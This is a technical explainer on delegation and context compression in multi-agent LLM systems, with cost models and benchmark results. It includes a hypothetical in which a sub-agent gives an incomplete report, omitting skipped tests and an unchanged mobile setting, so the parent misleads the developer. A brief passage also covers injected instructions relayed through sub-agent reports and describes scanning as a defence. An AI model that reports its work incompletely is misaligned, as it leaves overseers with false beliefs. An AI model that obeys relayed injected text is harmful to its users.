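A written brief depends on the parent's choice of words. *Latent Briefing* (Geist, 2026) describes a method from Ramp Labs that selects from the parent's history inside the sub-agent's model. The parent, Claude Sonnet 4, answers questions about a long document by sending smaller questions to a worker, Qwen-14B. Normally, the worker sees only its question and the document text, not the hypotheses the parent has tested or the approaches it has ruled out.

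With Latent Briefing, the worker receives a shortened KV cache of the parent's history:

1. The worker's model reads the history, which includes the parent's reasoning and earlier answers. More than 90% of it is usually unchanged since the previous call, so the program reuses those vectors.
2. The program measures how much attention the tokens of the new task pay to each position in the history, and adds up the scores over all the model's attention heads.
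3. It keeps the positions whose score exceeds median + t · MAD. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a score from the median, and t sets how strict the cut is.
4. It adjusts the remaining vectors with a version of Attention Matching, the method described earlier for shrinking a KV cache, and the worker answers from the result.

For example, if five positions score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1. With t = −1, the program keeps the three positions that score above 2. With t = 1, it keeps only the one that scores 10.

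Unlike the original method, this one uses the task as the query, so the same history yields a different selection for each task. Choosing the same positions for every head lets the program process the heads together, which cut the time from more than 30 seconds to a median of 1.7 seconds.

In April 2026, Geist reported results on 126 questions from LongBench v2, a reading test, in three groups of 42. At the best setting for each group, the worker used 42% to 57% fewer tokens, the whole system used 21% to 31% fewer, and accuracy was 3 points higher. The accuracy gain is less convincing than the token savings. It amounts to little more than one question per group, Geist picked the best of four settings after seeing the results, and the parent divides up the same question differently from run to run.

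The experiment never gives the worker a written brief of the parent's findings or the full history as text, so it doesn't show whether the vectors beat a good brief. As with the other vector methods, the developer has to run the worker's model, but the parent can be a hosted model because the program needs only the parent's text. A fork in Claude Code also reuses stored vectors, but it passes on the parent's full history and works only if the parent and sub-agent run on the same model.

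### What a fork and a brief cost

Suppose the login agent, with its 100,000 tokens of history, calls five sub-agents that make 20 calls each. With forks, each of the 100 calls includes the parent's history at the cached price. If that is a tenth of the normal price, the history costs

5 · 20 · 100,000 · 0.1 = 1,000,000 full-price tokens.

With a brief of 3,000 tokens, each sub-agent pays the full price once and the cached price 19 times:

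5 · (3,000 + 19 · 300) = 43,500 full-price tokens.

The brief is 23 times cheaper by this measure, which leaves out two costs. The parent has to write the briefs, and at the prices used earlier, output costs five times as much as new input. A fresh sub-agent also needs its own system prompt and tool definitions, which a fork already has in the parent's history. The table assumes that these take 10,000 tokens and that the sub-agents don't share a cache.

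| Cost for five sub-agents, in full-price tokens | Cached input at a tenth | Cached input at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| **Forks:** parent's history | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| **Briefs:** reading them | 43,500 | 29,250 |
| **Briefs:** writing them | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| **Briefs:** system prompts and tools | 145,000 | 97,500 |
| **Briefs:** total | 263,500 | 201,750 |

Briefs are still cheaper, by a factor of about four at a tenth and 2.5 at a twentieth. The table leaves out the text each sub-agent gathers as it works, which costs about the same either way if the sub-agents do the same work.

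A fresh sub-agent may have to reread files that a fork already has. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, a fork becomes cheaper in this example if each fresh sub-agent has to reread more than about 53,000 tokens at the start. That is over half of the parent's history, so it would be unusual for five narrow tasks.

Forks are also cheaper for very short tasks. Each forked call costs the equivalent of 10,000 full-price tokens for the history, while a fresh sub-agent costs about 28,000 upfront for its brief, system prompt and tools, plus 1,300 per call. The fork is cheaper for up to three calls, or up to six if cached input costs a twentieth of the full price. Anthropic's statement that a fork costs less for tasks that need the same context holds for a quick question about the parent's work, or for a task that needs most of what the parent has read, but not for five long, narrow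 jobs.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies the rereading of a shared document by every sub-agent as the main recurring cost of its design, and points to prefix caching as the remedy. The parent should therefore start all five briefs with their common text, worded identically, and put the individual task last. If the sub-agents also share a system prompt and tools, and the first starts before the others, the other four can reuse the shared part of its cache. In the example, sharing the 10,000 tokens of system prompt and tools would save 36,000 full-price tokens.

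## What should a sub-agent send back, and what should it keep?

When a sub-agent finishes, its parent normally receives only a final report. The files, logs and search results behind it stay in the sub-agent's context window. A good default report gives a short answer, the exact evidence for anything the parent will act on, and the path to a file containing the rest. The sub-agent should keep its history only if the parent is likely to ask a related question. An agent working alone can also get much of the benefit of delegation by replacing the history of each finished subtask with its result.

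### The report as compression

A sub-agent that reads 60,000 tokens and returns 300 has removed 99.5% of the text, far more than the median compaction in GitHub Copilot removes. It can cut more because its brief states the question and it writes after the work is done. The original text also remains available for a while. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default.

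The brief a sub-agent receives rarely covers what the parent will do with the answer. Suppose the login agent asks a sub-agent to make all sessions end after 15 minutes. The sub-agent searches the `server` folder, changes SESSION_TTL to 900 and runs the tests. 212 tests pass, and three for the mobile app are skipped because the machine has no phone simulator. The mobile app has its own setting in another folder, which is still 1800. The sub-agent reports that SESSION_TTL is now 900 and the tests pass. Both statements are true, but the parent tells the developer that every session now ends after 15 minutes and saves that claim in its notes, where it misleads the next session.

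| Form of report | What the parent receives | How it could notice the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | "SESSION_TTL is now 900 and the tests pass" | By repeating the work |
| Quoted evidence | Also the search command, which names only `server`, and the line "212 passed, 3 skipped" | By reading the evidence critically |
| File with a pointer | The summary and the path of the full test log | By opening the log |

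A sub-agent that overlooks the skipped tests may also fail to quote the line that reports them, so it is safer for a program to copy the command and its result unchanged.

Copying evidence also costs less per token than having the sub-agent's model write a summary. Suppose the parent makes 30 calls after receiving the report, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Reading each token of the report then costs as much as 1 + 29 · 0.1 = 3.9 full-price input tokens. If the sub-agent's model writes the token, the output adds 5, for a total of 8.9. Copied evidence can therefore be about 2.3 times as long as a written summary for the same money, although it takes up more of the parent's window.

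If a sub-agent must reply in a fixed format, a program can detect some omissions. In Volt, Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, an agent can apply one instruction to every item in a list. The program writes the answers to a file, so they don't fill the context window, and checks each against a format the agent specified. If an answer doesn't fit, the program requests a corrected one. JAZ, Li and colleagues' framework, similarly lets a caller specify the type of value that a sub-agent must return. The login agent could require one field for the folders searched and another for the tests skipped. The sub-agent then couldn't leave out either field, though it could still fill them in wrongly.

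A sub-agent's report can also pass on instructions that someone planted in a web page for the parent. Claude Code scans each report before the parent reads it and flags text that imitates its own system messages or mentions certain permission settings. It also labels the report as a sub-agent's output, which can't count as the user's approval. The scan doesn't determine whether the text is malicious, so the normal permission checks still matter.

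### A retrieval sub-agent that keeps its history

In *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents*, Ravula, Kowtha and colleagues (2026) tested a sub-agent that returns evidence instead of a summary and keeps its history between questions. They used GPT-5.4 to answer questions about records at ServiceNow, a business software company. A user might ask for a team's open requests, then ask which are overdue.

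The sub-agent looks up how the database is organised, then writes and runs queries, flagging one when it expects it to complete the task. If the flagged query runs without errors, the program sends the query and its result to the parent without another call to the sub-agent's model. The parent checks the evidence and writes the answer. If something is missing, it sends a correction to the same sub-agent, which still has its earlier queries and results.

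The researchers compared this design with a parent that did its own searching and with one that gave each request to a new sub-agent, which wrote up its findings. The table shows weighted averages over five tests with multi-turn conversations. The tests have 279 questions in all, and some questions appear in two of them.

| Design | Correct answers | Time per question | Model cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
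| Parent searches for itself | 92.8% | 67.8 s | $0.349 |
| Fresh sub-agent writes up its findings | 92.5% | 77.2 s | $0.149 |
| Persistent sub-agent returns evidence | 92.8% | 61.7 s | $0.192 |

Accuracy was practically the same across the designs, but time and cost differed. The persistent sub-agent was the fastest on average, and the fresh one was the cheapest. Using a sub-agent cost less than having the parent search for itself, partly because OpenAI charges extra for prompts above 272,000 tokens. In the longest conversation, the parent's largest prompt averaged about 494,000 tokens. Without the surcharge, having the parent search would have cost about $0.34 per question in that test instead of $0.51, compared with $0.29 for the persistent sub-agent.

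Having the sub-agent return evidence directly saved more time and money than having it keep its history. On 69 questions that included many dependent follow-ups, the full design, which did both, took 54.3 seconds and cost 12.1 cents per question. Making the sub-agent write up its findings added 17.7 seconds and raised the cost by 42%. Making it forget its history between questions added 4.3 seconds and raised the cost by 8%. Accuracy was 89.85% in all three cases.

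On the same questions, the parent's largest prompt averaged 104,000 tokens with this approach, compared with 68,800 when a fresh sub-agent wrote up its findings and 188,600 when the parent did the searching itself.

The sub-agent also sets the flag before it has seen the result. A query can run without errors and still return the wrong records, in which case only the parent can catch the mistake. In the traces that Ravula and colleagues analysed, the parent asked for more or corrected evidence on 11 of 279 questions. Database results are compact and exact, so they suit direct return better than a test log of several thousand lines, most of which the parent doesn't need.

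### Folding a finished branch

An agent can also do a subtask in its own context and then remove the details. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two tools for this. The branch tool starts a subtask with its own instructions, and the return tool ends it with a message. The program then deletes the steps in between and keeps only the message. The branch starts with the main thread's context, as a fork does, but the main thread waits until the branch finishes.

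Folding is cheaper than ordinary compaction because the text before the branch doesn't change, so it stays cached. Suppose the main thread has 40,000 tokens, and a branch adds 25,000 and returns a message of 200. Without folding, the next call reads 65,000 cached tokens, which cost as much as 6,500 at full price. With folding, the equivalent is 5,200, which includes 4,000 for the cached main thread, 200 to read the message and 1,000 to write it. The agent saves money on the next call, whereas the compaction in the earlier cost example took several calls to pay for itself.

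Sun and colleagues tested folding with Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, on 150 web research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The folding agent had a 32,768-token context window and could open up to ten branches. The table shows the share of tasks solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Method | Window | Research, before → after | Software, before → after |
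|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 327,680 tokens | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summary when the window is full | 32,768 tokens | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Folding | 32,768 tokens | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

Before training, folding did worse than the full history on both benchmarks. Rewarding only success was not enough to teach the agent to fold well. The main thread grew from 12,195 to 22,285 tokens on research questions, and the agent failed to finish more often. The researchers therefore added penalties for doing heavy work in the main thread once it was half full, for straying from a branch's subtask, and for failed tool calls. With these penalties, the main thread shrank to 7,752 tokens, while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total.

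The trained folding agent answered 12 more research questions correctly than the trained full-history agent, but resolved only three more software issues. It also made nearly twice as many tool calls on both benchmarks, so some of the gain probably came from searching more. GPT-5, which the researchers did not train, scored higher with its full history than any version of the smaller model, at 79.3% on research and 71.8% on software.

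### Sub-calls on text the parent never loads

In folding, the model still reads everything once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps a long input out of the parent's context. The input is stored as a variable in a Python session, and the model gets only its length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into slices and call another model on each slice. The answers go into variables, and the model sees only a short extract of what its code prints. It puts its final answer in a variable too, so the answer can be longer than a single reply.

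Because the calls run inside a program, one loop can start thousands of them, while a parent that writes each delegation separately can manage only a few. The login agent could use such a loop to classify every line of a year's server logs, even though the logs would never fit in its context window.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the parent and GPT-5 mini for the sub-calls. OpenCode, the coding agent in the table, also ran GPT-5. Scores are out of 100.

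| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 reads the input | Compaction | OpenCode, input in a file | Recursive model, no sub-calls | Recursive model, with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Totals over a long list | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
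| Comparing pairs of list entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, where the answer depends on a few parts of the input, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the context. An ordinary coding agent that searched a file did slightly better than the recursive model. Sub-calls mattered when the model had to judge almost every entry, since code alone can't tell what kind of question each entry asks. On the pairs task, GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read the input directly, even though the whole input fitted easily into its window. Allowing the sub-models to make sub-calls, up to three levels deep, raised the score to 76.0.

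The compaction baseline is weaker than it could be, because the researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small model, to write its summaries. With its sub-calls, the recursive model cost an average of $0.43 per task on the long list, three times as much as reading the input directly.

More levels of sub-calls did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 48.0 on the long list with one level and 26.0 with two. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and each level gave it more chances to fail and pass the failure up. Zhang and colleagues leave the risk of runaway sub-call costs to future work. Claude Code limits nesting to three layers by default. Volt instead requires a sub-agent to state, when it delegates, which part of its work it is handing over and which part it will still do. The program rejects the call if the sub-agent keeps nothing, so it can't pass on its whole task unchanged.

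### Subtask boundaries without a second agent

Delegation adds coordination work for the parent agent. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegated subtasks while updating Nushell, a command-line program, to a new version. In one stage, the parent tried 14 times to create sub-agents, with three attempts hitting a limit on how many could run, and made 12 calls just to wait for results. Delegating saves the parent no time when each step depends on the one before.

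Spine, published in October, lets one agent mark the start and end of a subtask, and subtasks can contain further subtasks. The program stores every step in a tree and builds the context for each model call from it, keeping unfinished subtasks in full and reducing finished ones to the result the agent submitted. In the Nushell update, the agent checked part of the parser in an inner subtask, closed it with a short result and continued with the parser. When it closed the whole parser subtask, its context fell from 65,815 tokens to 19,207. Spine still allows separate agents for independent tasks that can run in parallel.

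The researchers built Spine into Codex and tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Milestone, which has seven software projects with 98 dependent milestones. The score combines how many new functions work and how many old ones still work.

| Method | Milestones completed | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with its normal compaction | 14 | 38.1 | $681 |
| AgentDiet (a second model trims the history) | 12 | 36.5 | $1,099 |
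| Context folding, without the training | 13 | 37.1 | $596 |
| Sub-agents for every subtask | 17 | 42.4 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 19 | 42.6 | $461 |

Sub-agents and Spine had nearly the same score, and both beat plain Codex. The benefit therefore seems to come from separating finished work from unfinished work, which doesn't require a second agent. The sub-agent system cost almost four times as much as Spine because it made 32,650 model calls, three-quarters of them by sub-agents, compared with Spine's 8,792. But the sub-agent baseline used a new agent for every subtask, which is more than most agents would delegate. A lead of two milestones is also small enough to be chance.

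Two other results support the design. On three of the projects, limiting Spine to one level of subtasks lowered the score by 6 to 8 points and raised the cost. When the program hid the subtask markers from the model, the average prompt grew by 64% to 97%, probably because the agent lost track of which subtasks were open and closed them late. Spine also helped a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which completed 14 milestones in the coding agent Pi with Spine and 8 without it.

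### When delegation pays

MS-Eval, an office-task benchmark from Ding and colleagues, measures how well models judge when to delegate. The researchers labelled 89 of its 166 tasks as worth delegating and 77 as simple enough for one agent. The table shows how often each model departed from those labels. The last two columns, calculated from the benchmark's published indices, compare runs in which the model called sub-agents with single-agent runs on the same tasks. The cost column covers only solved tasks.

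| Model | Delegated a simple task | Kept a task worth delegating | Change in success rate | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −26% | 2.6 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −15% | 1.9 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +3% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +19% | 1.6 times |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +29% | 1.0 times |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | −25% | 1.7 times |

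Kimi K3 delegated sparingly and gained the most. But MiniMax-M3 delegated even less, and its success rate fell by a quarter on the 25 tasks where it delegated, so delegating sparingly doesn't guarantee a gain. The models delegated different tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The researchers also assigned the labels by judgement, using the task descriptions rather than trial runs.

When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the delegation plan they considered best for each task, it solved about as many tasks as a single agent and took about 13% fewer steps, but cost more than three times as much.

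Across the eight models, the system with sub-agents did better than a single agent in 625 cases and worse in 703. In almost half of the better cases, the main agent found a better solution without calling any sub-agent, so delegation wasn't the cause. Another 148 came from keeping heavy reading out of the main context, and 129 from working in parallel.

Reports matter most when something has gone wrong. In cases where a single agent succeeded but the system with sub-agents failed, more than half of the failures began with a sub-agent and carried through to the final result. Not all of these were omissions like the skipped mobile tests, but they show that a parent often fails to catch a sub-agent's mistake.

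### Should a sub-agent remember between calls?

A sub-agent can keep its knowledge in its own history, in a notes folder or in a store that it shares with others.

Resuming an earlier sub-agent restores its entire history, including tool results and reasoning. In Claude Code, the parent does this by sending a message to the sub-agent's ID. The built-in Explore and Plan sub-agents return no ID, so the parent can't resume them. Whether resuming saves money depends on how much a new sub-agent would have to reread. Suppose the old history has 60,000 tokens, the new task takes 20 calls, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Rereading the history from cache costs as much as 20 · 6,000 = 120,000 full-price tokens. A new sub-agent with the 3,000-token brief and 10,000 tokens of standing material from the earlier example costs as much as 52,700 full-price tokens, including the output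 for the brief. Each token it rereads at the start costs as much as 2.9 full-price tokens over the 20 calls, so resuming is cheaper only if the new sub-agent would reread more than about 23,000 tokens. If the cache has expired, the threshold rises to about 42,000.

Resuming therefore suits questions that build on each other. In the ServiceNow tests, the persistent sub-agent was 9% cheaper than a fresh one on the questions with dependent follow-ups, but more expensive on average across all five tests. A resumed sub-agent's history can also be out of date. If the parent has changed SESSION_TTL since the sub-agent read the settings file, the history still contains the old value, so the parent should name the changed files in its message.

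A notes folder is smaller than a full history and lasts longer, so it suits specialists such as the code reviewer mentioned earlier. A Claude Code sub-agent with such a folder loads only the start of its index, as a main session does, and opens other notes as needed.

If the folder belongs to one project, a team can also put it under version control so that each colleague's reviewer reads the same notes. But this also spreads mistakes. If the login sub-agent wrongly recorded that SESSION_TTL sets the length of every session, each later sub-agent that read the note would start with the same error. In the tool-choice simulation described earlier, an agent that never retired outdated entries did a third worse than one with no memory.

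Another problem is that sub-agents can interfere with each other's notes. Claude Code names the notes folder after the sub-agent, so two reviewers with the same name that run at the same time may edit the same file, and one could overwrite the other's note. They could also record opposite conclusions before either has read the other's. Neither Ravula and colleagues nor Anthropic reports how often these conflicts happen or how much harm they do.

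A cautious design would let sub-agents read the shared store but not write to it. They would propose new entries in their reports, and the parent could compare each proposal with the existing notes and save it with its date and the file or test that supports it. The entry on session length would include the line "212 passed, 3 skipped", which would give a later reader a reason to check the mobile app.
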